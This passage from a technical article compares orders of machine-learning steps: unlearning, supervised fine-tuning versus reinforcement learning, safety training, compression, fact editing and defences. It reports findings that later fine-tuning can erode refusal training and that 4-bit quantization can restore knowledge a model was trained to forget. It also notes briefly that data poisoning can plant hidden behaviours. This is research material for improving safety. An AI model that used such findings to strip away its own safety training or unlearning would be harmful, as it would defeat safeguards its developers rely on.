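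The initial difference is almost never zero. It is always zero if every input in A is at right angles to every input in B, which is the linear version of using separate weights. Otherwise it is zero only if the targets happen to have the right values. If both targets in the one-weight example were 1, both orders would give 0.75.

The theorem is narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. Gradient ascent on a squared error doesn't converge, so it magnifies any initial difference along these directions, including one caused by a different random seed. The bound may also apply only after more steps than a developer would run, since prolonged gradient ascent tends to ruin a language model. Researchers therefore needed an experiment to determine whether order matters within the first few steps.

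### Four positions for one safety stage

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with between 1 and 14 billion weights, on four datasets. Three always came in the same order: general instructions, facts about fictitious authors (TOFU), and worked solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The fourth contained 4,500 refusals of unsafe requests, which they placed first, second, third or last. They then tried to make each model forget the refusals. Without the safety stage, the other three stages are the same and in the same order, so successful forgetting should have made all four versions of a model the same.

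They used gradient ascent and two gentler methods, NPO and SimNPO, which push less hard as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. Their forget score measures how far the average log-probability of a set of refusal phrases fell, so a higher score means more forgetting. These are the scores after one pass of gradient ascent through the safety data:

| Position of safety stage | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
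|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 14.85 | 0.48 | 5.33 | 0.12 |
| Second | 5.34 | 7.20 | 0.33 | 10.08 | 1.37 |
| Third | 6.35 | 8.22 | 0.62 | 8.14 | 2.70 |
| Last | 0.18 | 2.92 | 0.15 | 0.55 | −0.86 |

The columns cannot be compared with one another, because the two largest models had a lower learning rate during unlearning. Within each column, the model forgot least when the safety stage had come last, and in Qwen 14B refusals even became more likely. Yu and colleagues call this the *recency effect* and mention one exception among the 15 model-method pairs, but their results contain two, both with SimNPO, one in each Qwen model.

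The one-weight example suggests a partial explanation. Gradient ascent starts slowly when the error is small, and the error tends to be smallest on the data a model has just learned. This does not explain why some of the Llama models diverged even though they gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning.

Order also changed how much other skills were damaged. With gradient ascent, the change in GSM8K accuracy varied by 24 percentage points across the four positions in Llama 13B and by 28 points in Qwen 14B. Models that forgot slowly often had less damage to other skills, but in Qwen 1.5B the model that forgot least under gradient ascent lost the most accuracy in mathematics.

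Most of these figures come from single runs. Yu and colleagues used four random seeds only for Qwen 1.5B, where the results for each position were similar across seeds in the first few steps and then diverged. The recency effect is consistent enough across models to be convincing, but the exact ranking of the first three positions probably isn't reliable.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model three answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts: a refusal and two compliant openings with different wording. They taught the answers in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to make the model unlearn one of the compliant openings. In the two orders where the model had learned that opening first, the other compliant opening also became less likely. In the remaining four, only the targeted opening did. A developer who tested only the targeted opening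 would have overestimated the success of unlearning in those four orders.

All of this applies to *local* methods, which use only gradients from the data to be forgotten. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that also use the data to be kept, that prepare for unlearning during training, or that offer formal guarantees based on fuller access. A developer who needs to delete data on request therefore has good reason to keep the other training data, or saved copies of the model from before each stage. (Compressing the model after unlearning can change the outcome again.)

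### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The most common decision about order concerns two kinds of fine-tuning. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses *reinforcement learning* (RL) to mean training a model on its own answers, with a reward that makes the better ones more likely.

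The main argument for starting with SFT is that RL needs some good answers to reward. A widely used method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

*What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that if every answer in the group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question, although the developer still pays for the computing. Suppose a model answers each question eight times. If it is right 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups contain a correct answer. If SFT first raises its accuracy to 50%, more than 99% of groups contain both right and wrong answers.

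RL can correct a weakness in SFT. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that SFT is especially vulnerable when the examples differ sharply from the situations a model reaches when it writes by itself. For example, a model that has seen only flawless solutions has not practised recovering from its own mistakes.

#### A direct comparison of the two orders

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model in both orders and averaged its scores on five mathematics tests:

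| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 34.0 |
| SFT alone | 47.3 |
| RL alone | 49.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.5 |
| RL, then SFT | 37.4 |

SFT then RL scores 15.1 points higher than RL then SFT. The interaction is 52.5 − 47.3 − 49.4 + 34.0 = −10.2 points for SFT then RL, and −25.3 points for the reverse. A negative interaction is unsurprising in the better order, since both stages teach mathematics and some of their benefit overlaps. In the worse order, adding SFT removed 12 of the points the model had gained from RL.

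Overwriting alone does not explain this drop, because a model that had lost all trace of RL should have scored about 47, like SFT alone. Fu and colleagues found that RL had left the model with very low *entropy*, meaning that it put nearly all its probability on one continuation at each point. SFT made the entropy jump, after which it fell and then levelled off after about 90 steps. They conclude that RL had reduced the model's capacity to learn from further training. Limiting how far SFT could change the model raised the score only slightly, to 38.3.

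Fu and colleagues used a low learning rate for SFT in that work, and later researchers got much better results from SFT with a higher one. The 15-point gap might therefore differ in a well-tuned system, but it is large enough to make SFT then RL the sensible default for mathematics.

#### Can either order preserve the first stage?

*On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training* (Niu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) claims that the second stage damages the first in either order. For SFT followed by RL, its theorem assumes that SFT has made the model match the distribution of example answers perfectly. RL then multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where *r* is the reward and β controls how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. Suppose half the examples are brief and half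 are long, the reward is 1 for brief answers and 0 for long ones, and β is 1. RL raises the share of brief answers from 50% to 73%, and the average error on the examples rises from 0.69 to 0.81.

The proof shows only that the error cannot fall, although the surrounding text says it must rise. The error does rise whenever RL changes the model's answers to these prompts, but this is nearly true by definition, because a model that already fits the examples perfectly can only get worse at fitting them. The model may still get better at the task, since users in the example might prefer the brief answers.

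For the reverse order, Niu and colleagues assume that RL has reached a local peak in reward, that SFT moves the model away from that peak by at least some minimum amount, and that reward falls at least in proportion to the distance moved. These assumptions directly imply that SFT lowers the reward. But when RL includes the restraint described above, it stops short of the highest reward, so later training could in principle increase the reward.

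One experiment tested both orders of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) on a 0.6-billion-parameter model that judged whether sentences were grammatical. When RL followed SFT, the error on the SFT examples rose above that of the original model. When SFT followed RL, accuracy ended at 67.2%, compared with 69.5% before any fine-tuning. The two results use different measures, error on example answers and accuracy, so the experiment does not show which order produces the better model.

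Their first theorem does give a reason to finish with SFT in some systems. If a clinic needs every summary to closely follow the wording and layout of its examples, a last round of SFT will keep the model nearer to those examples. A developer can also use each method more than once. According to Niu and colleagues, DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model by alternating SFT and RL twice, and built R1-Zero from the same base model with RL alone.

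The length of the first stage also matters. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained models to navigate screens, starting RL after one to five passes of SFT. The model with one pass began RL with a lower reward than the others but finished with the highest. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics: a more restrained form of SFT left the model with higher entropy, and during RL it eventually overtook a model that had started from ordinary SFT. The version with the best score after SFT may therefore not be the best starting point for RL, so it's worth trying RL from several saved versions.

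### Safety training before or after domain training

Putting safety training last seems better, because later training tends to have more influence on a model's behaviour. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a model trained first with SFT to activate specialist capabilities and then with RL to strengthen safety, but it does not compare this with the reverse order. Putting specialist training first also lets developers teach and test refusals on the model that will answer users.

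Safety training is often fragile when other training follows it. The evidence collected in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) includes findings that ten adversarial examples can be enough to undo it and that it mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Harmless data can also affect safety. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that when models were fine-tuned on medical, programming and science data after safety training, merely reformatting the answers in that data could make them safer or less safe.

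Many developers cannot choose this order, however. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can only train it on its own data after the original safety training. It can add another round of safety training at the end, but its customers may then fine-tune the model again. The results of Yu and colleagues suggest that the advantage of coming last can disappear quickly. In Llama 1B, a single later stage raised the forget score under gradient ascent from 0.18 to 6.35.

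Safety training can also begin during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion words and word fragments. Their safety data included harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers, examples of refusals and, in some models, a special tag marking harmful text. They introduced these data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%, and used only safe text until then. Another model was trained only on safe text throughout.

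The best time to introduce safety data depended on how the model generated text at run time. With ordinary generation, introducing the data after 20% or 60% of pretraining produced the safest models, both immediately after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, a start at 20% worked best. The model that had seen only safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining. Sam and colleagues also tried a generation method that repeatedly discards the candidate answers most likely to lead to the harmful-text tag. With that method, including the safety data from the beginning was generally best, perhaps because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant.

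Models that started on safety data earlier also received more of it in total, so the experiment does not separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. Quantity alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a cleaner test would give every model the same amount. Waiting had no obvious benefit for general ability, since average scores on standard tests were 37.2% with safety data from the start and 35.6% with a start at 60%.

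### When mixing removes the choice

A developer who has both datasets at once can often avoid choosing an order by shuffling them into a single stage. In the earlier example of a weight pulled towards 1 and 3, training for 100 steps on each dataset in turn gave final weights that differed by 0.80 between the two orders. If the developer alternates datasets after every step instead, the weight ends near 1.73 whichever dataset goes first, and the difference is less than 0.01. Using the average of the two gradients at every step removes the need to choose an order.

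A and B still interact when they are mixed. Training on A alone for 100 steps moves the weight to 0.63, and training on B alone moves it to 1.90. These separate effects add up to 2.54, but training on the mixture moves the weight to 1.73. The developer also has to choose the proportions of the mixture, and a poor choice may do as much harm as a poor order.

Mixing is harder when the two stages learn in different ways. Fu and colleagues' method, which applies SFT and RL together, averaged a reported 59.1 on their five mathematics tests, compared with 52.5 for SFT then RL. In a preliminary trial, even training on an equally weighted sum of the two objectives was more efficient than training in separate stages. But *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) reported an experiment on mathematics problems in which a mixture with a fixed weight of 1 did worse than both SFT then RL and RL alone, so equal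 weights do not guarantee a good balance.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that several claims in favour of mixing rested on faulty comparisons. One bug in widely used training software discarded all but the first part of each batch's gradient. Another gave a group of short answers the same weight as a group of long ones. Fixing both raised the average score of SFT alone from 48.3 to 54.0. The mixed methods ran on different software without the first and more serious bug, so that bug lowered only the scores they were compared against. The comparison by Fu and colleagues had a separate problem, the low learning rate for SFT.

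With these faults corrected, SFT then RL averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests with the Qwen model, while the best published mixed method, by Fu and colleagues, scored 53.2. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model, which started out weaker at mathematics, the corresponding scores on a slightly smaller set of tests were 43.7 and 21.5. The Llama model was already earning about 60% of the available reward when RL began after SFT, whereas the two mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues reran never exceeded 30%. In mixed training, RL has little reward to learn from until the model can solve some of the problems.

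These results favour separate stages for mathematics, with some reservations. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five mixed methods, once each, and took the other scores from earlier papers. On three tests outside mathematics, the method of Fu and colleagues scored higher than SFT then RL (62.5 against 59.9). The comparison also does not rule out a mixed stage after a proper round of SFT, a combination that none of the mixed-method papers had tried.

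Safety and domain data often cannot be fully mixed, because different organisations hold them or because the domain data arrive only after safety training has finished. Including some safety examples in the domain data may still help. In tests of defences against the loss of safety, *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) describes adding safety examples equal to 3% of harmless fine-tuning datasets and 10% of harmful ones. The clinic's developer could add safety examples to the hospital records in the same way, but would still need to test refusals after the last stage, because the supplier tested the model before it was trained on those records.

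## Choosing the order of compression, edits and defences

After training, a developer may want to compress the model, correct facts in it, make it forget certain data or protect it against attacks. Each intervention starts from the weights left by the previous one, so order matters for much the same reason as in training. Compression can also remove an earlier edit, because it discards detail and an edit may consist almost entirely of detail.

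### How rounding can erase a change

Quantization in its simplest form rounds every weight in a group to the nearest multiple of a step size *s*. With *N* bits, a common choice is

*s* = (size of the largest weight in the group) / (2<sup>*N*−1</sup> − 1).

Suppose the largest weight is 0.7, which gives a step of 0.1 at 4 bits. Another weight in the group is 0.32, and unlearning raises it to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the quantized model has the same weight it would have had without unlearning. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, so the two values round to roughly 0.320 and 0.342 and the quantized model keeps the change.

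Rounding can also exaggerate a change. If unlearning raises a weight from 0.34 to 0.36, the 4-bit value jumps from 0.3 to 0.4. The change is a fifth of a step and grows fivefold, although *QUAIL* (2026) gives the rule that changes smaller than half a step disappear. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) states more exactly that a change disappears if the old and new values lie in the same rounding interval. If weights lie evenly across their intervals, a change of one-fiftieth of a step pushes about one weight in fifty over a boundary, so most of a small, widely scattered change disappears and the rest becomes much too large.

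Pruning also changes the rounding. Suppose a pruning method removes the 0.7 weight because its input is nearly always zero, and the largest weight left is 0.35. The 4-bit step shrinks to 0.05, so 0.32 rounds to 0.30 and 0.34 to 0.35, and the first change now survives. If quantization comes first, it can remove differences between weights that pruning relies on. With a step of 0.1, weights of 0.12 and 0.08 both become 0.1, and a method that removes the smallest weights can no longer rank them.

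### Edits, unlearning and compression combined

An early broad study, *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, covers 417 combinations of ten methods. Three are for editing facts: ordinary fine-tuning, training a low-rank (LoRA) adapter, and MEMIT, which calculates a change to selected layers. Three are for unlearning: gradient ascent; gradient difference, which also trains on data the model should keep; and RMU, which disturbs the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject. The other four compress the model, with Wanda and SparseGPT pruning it and GPTQ and AWQ quantizing it. Most experiments used Llama-3 8B, and others used Mistral 7B Instruct and Yi 1.5 9B Chat.

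For editing, Kolbeinsson and colleagues used ten batches of 50 facts. The table gives the edit success rate, as a percentage, in the better order and then in the worse one, with either 25% of weights pruned or 4-bit quantization. These figures are calculated from two published metrics, Order-free Error and Order Sensitivity, so they may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Compression | Fine-tuning | MEMIT | LoRA |
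|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 99 / 96 | 95 / 71 | 95 / 87 |
| SparseGPT | 99 / 96 | 91 / 87 | 86 / 85 |
| AWQ | 99 / 95 | 93 / 92 | 100 / 92 |
| GPTQ | 79 / 43 | 84 / 81 | 58 / 21 |

With both pruning methods, pruning before editing generally worked better. AWQ also worked better before editing, but GPTQ worked better after it, so a developer can't rely on a single ordering rule for quantization. Choosing AWQ over GPTQ helped more than choosing the right order for GPTQ.

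Most compressed models have to be decompressed before anyone can edit them, so when Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested compressing first, they compressed the model again after the edit, using the same method. The second compression may have done less damage because the model had already adapted to the first, though the experiment does not isolate this effect. The results for editing and compression also varied more between models than the other results did, so the preferred orders for Llama-3 8B may not hold for other models.

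For unlearning, the researchers measured accuracy on 3,260 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where guessing would score 25%. Unlearning generally worked better before compression. With RMU, swapping the order changed accuracy by 18 points when the compression was GPTQ but by only 1 point when it was AWQ. With gradient difference, swapping the order changed accuracy by 17 points for Wanda pruning and 22 for SparseGPT pruning, while quantizing first sometimes worked better. The better order for gradient ascent was the opposite of that for RMU, but gradient ascent unlearned so poorly that this result means little.

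When the unlearning method was RMU, swapping the order of editing and unlearning changed edit success by no more than 1 point. With gradient difference, swapping the order changed it by 40 to 67 points, although the better order gave a success rate of at least 93%. The likely reason is that gradient difference overwrites earlier edits, but the model can still be edited afterwards.

#### Why a general benchmark missed the interactions

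Across the editing and compression combinations in the table, MMLU accuracy in the better order stayed between 58% and 60%, while edit success ranged from 58% to 100%. Learning 50 particular facts barely changes a model's answers on a test of general knowledge, so its score stays about the same even when a batch of edits fails.

MMLU is a reasonable way to detect overall deterioration in a model, but a poor test of whether a narrow change has survived. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues swapped the order of gradient difference and GPTQ, the MMLU score changed by 24 points.

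### Weaker compression first

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, propose a more general rule for compression, the Progressive Intensity Hypothesis. It concerns two compression methods, *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub>, and a performance measure *M*, where higher is better. The *order advantage* of putting *f*<sub>1</sub> first is the order effect on *M*, counted as positive when that order scores higher. The performance gap is *M*(*f*<sub>1</sub> alone) − *M*(*f*<sub>2</sub> alone). If the gap is positive, *f*<sub>2</sub> does more harm and counts as the stronger method. The hypothesis is that the advantage of putting *f*<sub>1</sub> first grows as this gap grows, so Kim and colleagues advise applying weaker compression first.

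Pruning 20% of a model and quantizing it to 6 bits are hard to compare directly, so each can be converted to the amount of quantization that would give the same accuracy. For example, suppose a classifier has 70% accuracy when its bits are halved and 60% when they are quartered. A pruned version with 65% accuracy then counts as compressed threefold, whatever its actual size, because 65% is midway between the two.

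#### Disjoint selectivity and interference

The theory is simplest when each part of the model undergoes exactly one of the two methods, whichever runs first. Kim and colleagues call this *disjoint selectivity*. It holds if pruning removes whole layers and quantization rounds the layers that remain.

Suppose one layer of a three-layer model must be removed and the other two quantized. Removing each layer would cause an error of 4, 5 and 9 respectively, and quantizing any layer causes an error of 1. Pruning first removes the first layer, for a total error of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If quantization comes first, rounding may make the second layer look the most dispensable, and removing it gives a total of 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. The third layer contributes 1 either way. The first theorem of Kim and colleagues states that only layers pruned in one order and kept in the other affect the comparison. Their second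 theorem adds that gentler quantization causes fewer such mistakes, so the disadvantage of quantizing first shrinks.

This proof is narrower than the slogan. It assumes that pruning an untouched model picks the least harmful layers and that quantization errors are tiny by comparison. Under those assumptions, quantizing first can at best match pruning first. The theory shows a trend in the advantage of one order over the other, but evidence that quantizing first is ever better has to come from experiments.

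Disjoint selectivity fails if pruning removes individual weights from a group that quantization rounds together. The first method then changes the weights that the second works on, which causes extra error that Kim and colleagues call *interference*. They argue that interference depends on how much the developer prunes and not on the number of bits, so it shifts the advantage of one order over the other without changing the trend.

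#### Results for light pruning

The clearest figures are for 5% pruning combined with QuaRot, a quantization method that first rotates the weights to spread out extreme values. Performance is measured by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A positive number in the table means that quantizing first gave the better model, and a negative number means that pruning first did.

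| Bits | SparseGPT | SLEB |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.003 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.013 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.017 | −0.057 |
| 4 | −49.899 | −9.379 |

SparseGPT removes individual weights, while SLEB removes entire sublayers. From 6 bits upwards, SLEB removed the same sublayers in both orders, so the difference is exactly zero. At 4 bits, quantizing first was worse by 49.899 perplexity points with SparseGPT and by 9.379 with SLEB. LLaMA 3 8B, one of the models in the study, has a perplexity of 6.137 before compression and 6.140 after 5% pruning with SparseGPT, so a gap of 50 points means that the worse order ruined the model.

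These results fit the hypothesis, since 5% pruning is mild and 4-bit quantization is harsh. They hardly test its prediction about when quantization should come first, because quantizing first never beats pruning first by more than 0.002 points. The SparseGPT column also seems to conflict with the claim that interference does not depend on the number of bits. Kim and colleagues themselves interpret the column as showing that interference grows as precision falls.

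Across 16 pairs of methods, the advantage of the better order generally grew with the difference in strength between the two methods. When quantizing first worked better, the benefit was often marginal in language models but considerably larger in image classifiers. In another experiment, the researchers pruned LLaMA 3 8B by 30% in total over two rounds, with quantization in between. The results were better when more of the pruning came in the second round.

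Rotation may account for part of the effect at higher pruning ratios. Pruning 30% of LLaMA 3 8B with SparseGPT gave a perplexity of 6.894 without rotation and 8.504 with it, even though nothing had been rounded. At 5% pruning the difference was only 0.014, so rotation can't explain the large gap at 4 bits.

According to Kim and colleagues, the pattern can reverse when compression is so harsh that the model collapses, or when full retraining afterwards matters more than the starting point. It can also weaken as the pruning ratio increases, because more layers then depend on the order. For a particular pair of methods, the hypothesis doesn't predict the size of an order effect or reliably predict its direction, so it is most useful for deciding which order to try first.

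#### The case for always pruning first

According to Kim and colleagues, Harma and colleagues (2025) proved that pruning and quantization interact and concluded that pruning should always come first. They worked with two simple methods, pruning that removes the smallest weights and quantization that scales each block by its largest weight. The conclusion makes sense for that pair because removing small weights usually leaves the largest weight, and therefore the step size, unchanged. Quantizing first creates ties, such as the one between 0.12 and 0.08 above, and pruning may then remove the wrong weight.

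Some of the methods that Kim and colleagues tested work differently. They choose weights by their effect on the output, adjust the weights that remain, or rotate weights before rounding. So the two papers differ mainly on how far a result for simple methods extends. Their advice is the same whenever pruning is the gentler step, as in the 4-bit results above. It differs for heavy pruning with mild quantization, but in that case the order may make little difference to a language model.

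### Quantizing a model after unlearning

Compression can bring back what a model was trained to forget, which is more worrying than a loss of accuracy. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained to forget a set of BBC news articles kept on average about 13% of the original model's knowledge of them at full precision, but about 54% after 4-bit quantization. Abitante and colleagues used the same benchmark and found no such recovery in most of their tests. The table compares the two studies' results for one method, gradient ascent combined with training on the data to keep. The scores measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones, and both rows for the original model come from Abitante and colleagues.

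| Model | Articles to forget | Articles to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 63.7 | 55.2 |
| Original, 4 bits | 55.1 | 49.7 |
| Unlearned (Wang), full precision | 28.9 | 34.2 |
| Unlearned (Wang), 4 bits | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Unlearned (Abitante), full precision | 57.0 | 49.6 |
| Unlearned (Abitante), 4 bits | 48.2 | 40.1 |

Wang and colleagues found that quantization restored both kinds of knowledge and left a model close to the original at 4 bits, as one would expect if rounding had erased most of unlearning's changes, both useful and harmful. In the other experiment, unlearning had barely worked, so there was little to undo, and quantization made the model worse at everything. A lower score after quantization therefore doesn't prove that forgetting is robust. The developer also needs to know how well unlearning worked at full precision and how the original model scores at 4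 bits.

#### Small updates and sharp valleys

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, measured how much existing unlearning methods change a model's weights. The average change per weight was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the narrowest rounding interval of NF4, a widely used 4-bit format. If the weights lie evenly in their intervals, at most about one in 47 would cross a boundary. They report that methods that unlearned effectively lost some of the effect at 4 bits, while methods that survived quantization had lowered accuracy on the unwanted subject by an average of only 1.6 points. The recovery in accuracy on that subject after quantization was modest, however, given as 6 to 7 percentage points in the paper's introduction and up to 5 in its abstract.

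Wang and colleagues give an explanation based on curvature. If unlearning leaves the model at a narrow minimum of the error it is minimising, even small weight changes from rounding can raise that error substantially. A disturbance *d* of the weights changes the error by about *g*·*d* + ½*d*·*Hd*, where *g* is the gradient and *H* the curvature matrix, so a large *H* magnifies the effect. This is compatible with the rounding account, which describes how far the weights move, because curvature affects how much that movement changes the error.

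#### Making forgetting survive

One remedy is to make the changes larger, and another is to prepare the model for rounding while it unlearns. Wang and colleagues take the second approach. They simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for the unwanted data. For the method in the table, this lowers the 4-bit score on the articles to forget from 50.1 to 28.3, but it also lowers the score on the articles to keep from 47.7 to 32.8.

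Abitante and colleagues make the changes larger by unlearning through a LoRA adapter with a high learning rate and merging it into the model before quantization. In the best case, with text from the Harry Potter books, both measures of remembered content were almost zero at 4 bits, and the score on related material that the model should retain rose from 44.1 to 50.3. But with another unlearning method on the same books, LoRA reduced verbatim recall at 4 bits from 41.2 to 20.3 while raising the score for knowledge of the books from 25.6 to 36.6.

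Sadhu and colleagues enlarge any change smaller than a set minimum and claim that this guarantees the change will survive NF4 quantization. Their minimum is the width of NF4's narrowest rounding interval, but a weight in a wider interval can move that far and still round to the same value. The measured result is more persuasive than the guarantee, because accuracy on the unwanted subject fell by another 4 points after quantization.

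Other recent methods hold up reasonably well, but not completely. In *KUDA* (2026), forgetting largely held at both 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) also claims robustness, but at 4 bits its score for knowledge of the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8, while its score for the books fell. For now, 4-bit quantization can undo unlearning often enough that developers who test only at full precision learn little about the model that users will receive.

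### Pruning, quantization and distillation

Developers often follow compression with *distillation*, which trains the compressed model to imitate the outputs of the original. Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Prune-Quantize-Distill*, compared four orders of the three steps on three image classifiers. They pruned half the weights and trained the models to work at 8 bits, allotting 20 passes through the data to pruning, 40 to quantization and 40 to distillation. These are the accuracies:

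| Order | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune, quantize, distil | 79.6% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| Prune, distil, quantize | 79.0% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| Quantize, prune, distil | 78.5% | 77.4% | 80.3% |
| Quantize, distil, prune | 76.6% | 75.1% | 78.8% |

All four orders produced models of the same size and nearly the same speed, so the order can be chosen for accuracy. Pruning last gave the lowest accuracy for every classifier, 2.6 to 3.6 points below the best order, plausibly because pruning undoes part of what distillation has just repaired. The ranking also agrees with the weaker-first rule, since pruning alone improved accuracy on all three classifiers while quantization alone reduced it.

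The smaller gaps are less reliable because Zhou and Shen do not report the variation between repeated runs. Their starting models also seem undertrained. ResNet-18 reached only 78.4% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, while the much smaller ResNet-20 reached 91.7% on the same set elsewhere in the paper. Extra training during compression could have improved such models for reasons unrelated to order. The two orders they left out both begin with distillation, so the study doesn't show how bad it is to put this repair step first.

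### Combining defences

Defences can interfere with one another even when each works as intended. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed research on how a defence against one risk can make a model more or less vulnerable to others. They conjectured that most of these side effects come from *overfitting*, where a model performs much better on its training data than on new data, and from *memorization* of individual examples. They used this conjecture to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and confirmed both by experiment.

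Adversarial training, for example, trains a model on inputs deliberately altered to cause mistakes, so that similar attacks fail later. *Amulet* (2025), which introduces a software library for testing such interactions, cites findings that adversarial training can increase risks to privacy and fairness. The conjecture could explain the privacy risk. To resist small alterations, the model has to give the same answer for inputs close to each training example, which can make those examples stand out. An attacker may then find it easier to tell whether a certain patient's record was in the training data.

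This interaction does not necessarily depend on order. Moving adversarial training earlier or later may leave the privacy risk in place. If it does, the developer has to weaken one defence, add another or accept the risk.

One defence can destroy another, as happens with some watermarks. Some owners watermark a model by training it to respond unusually to secret inputs, so that they can later recognise a stolen copy. An attacker who *poisons* a model uses the same technique, planting examples in the training data to create a hidden behaviour. A defence that removes the effects of poisoning may therefore also remove the watermark.

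*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) turns this into a method for predicting conflicts. For two defences applied at different stages of development, the method predicts a conflict if the first relies on a vulnerability that the second protects against, and no conflict otherwise. It predicts conflicts in five of the 24 such combinations that the paper lists. For two defences at the same stage, the prediction depends on whether the second changes the model globally or only locally. The paper reports that this method predicts conflicts more accurately than a naive rule based on the stages alone.

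Reordering does not always solve the watermark problem, because a watermark that depends on altered training data has to come before a defence that acts during training. The owner may then need a different kind of watermark. The questions also predict only whether two defences conflict, not how much protection either loses. *Amulet* noted in 2025 that no one had yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind unintended interactions. Until someone does, the developer has to measure the defences together.

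### A procedure for choosing the order

Suppose the clinic from the earlier examples has to remove one hospital's records from its transcription model, correct the maximum dose of a drug, and quantize the model to 4 bits so it runs on local machines. The developer could proceed as follows.

1. **Write down what each step must achieve.** Here that means one test for knowledge of the hospital's records, one for the dose (with several wordings of the question) and one for the quality of summaries. Existing protections, such as refusals or a watermark, each need their own test. The developer runs all of them on the original model, and again on a 4-bit copy of it, because the copy shows what quantization does by itself.

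2. **Choose a provisional order.** Measuring each step alone shows which compression is gentler and should come first. Unlearning usually goes before compression, and training that repairs damage usually goes after the step that causes it. A defence should not precede another that removes what it relies on. For this clinic, a sensible first attempt is to unlearn, then edit, then quantize.

3. **Test the reverse.** The developer swaps neighbouring steps and compares the finished models, taking care to count every recompression as a step. Kim and colleagues point out that a series of such swaps can turn any order into any other. But the best order for a pair may change when a third step is present, as the earlier result for unlearning, editing and pruning suggests, so the developer should judge each swap within the full sequence. With only three steps, it may be simplest to build all six orders.

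4. **Re-measure every earlier property after each step.** After the edit, the developer tests the dose and also checks that the hospital's records have not returned. After quantization, both tests run again, along with the tests for summaries and protections. If a score drops, the developer then knows which step to repeat, replace or move.

The developer should judge the model by test results for the exact file and precision that the clinic will use. If clinics will quantize the model themselves, the tests should include the 4-bit formats they are likely to choose.

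## Combining models by adding or averaging their weights

Developers can also combine separately trained models by *merging* them, which means doing arithmetic on their weights to produce a single model, with no further training. Merging provides the strongest evidence that learned components can sometimes be separated, because skills from independent training runs often survive when a developer adds the weight changes together. But merging some pairs of good models produces a model that is worse than the base model they both came from.

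### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a *task vector* as the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights:

τ = θ<sub>fine-tuned</sub> − θ<sub>base</sub>.

If fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.30 to 0.34, the task vector has 0.04 in that position. To combine skills A and B, a developer adds their task vectors together, multiplies the sum by a scale λ, and adds the result to the base model's weights, giving θ<sub>base</sub> + λ(τ<sub>A</sub> + τ<sub>B</sub>). The developer chooses λ by testing different values on held-out examples. Subtracting a skill's vector is meant to weaken that skill.

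Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images to text, separately on eight tasks such as recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite photos. For each task, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned weights to get a "task vector". Adding two task vectors to the original model produced a model with, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of the separate fine-tuned models. The best model made with all eight vectors had 91.2%. They also fine-tuned a GPT-2 language model on toxic comments and subtracted that task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

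### Weight disentanglement

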